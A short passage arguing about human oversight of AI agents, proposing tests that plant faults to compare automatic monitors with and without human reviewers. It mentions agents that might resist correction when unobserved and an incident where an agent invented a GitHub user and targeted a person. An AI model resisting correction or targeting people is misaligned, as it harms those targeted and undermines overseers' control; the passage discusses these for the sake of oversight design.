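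Developers could test whether human reviewers help by planting faults in an agent's work and comparing how many an automatic monitor catches with and without reviewers. The safety case for constant human checking would weaken if reviewers added nothing across many such tests and agents reliably accepted correction even when they had a reason to resist and no sign that they were being tested. More incidents like the invented GitHub user would strengthen the case for keeping people able to stop a system. They would also support giving those people better tools, because the agent in that incident targeted a person.

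Tests can show whether people catch errors, but not who is entitled to decide a system's goals. People may reasonably want a say in decisions about their own health, work or city even if a machine could predict their answers, and they may change their minds once they see the consequences.
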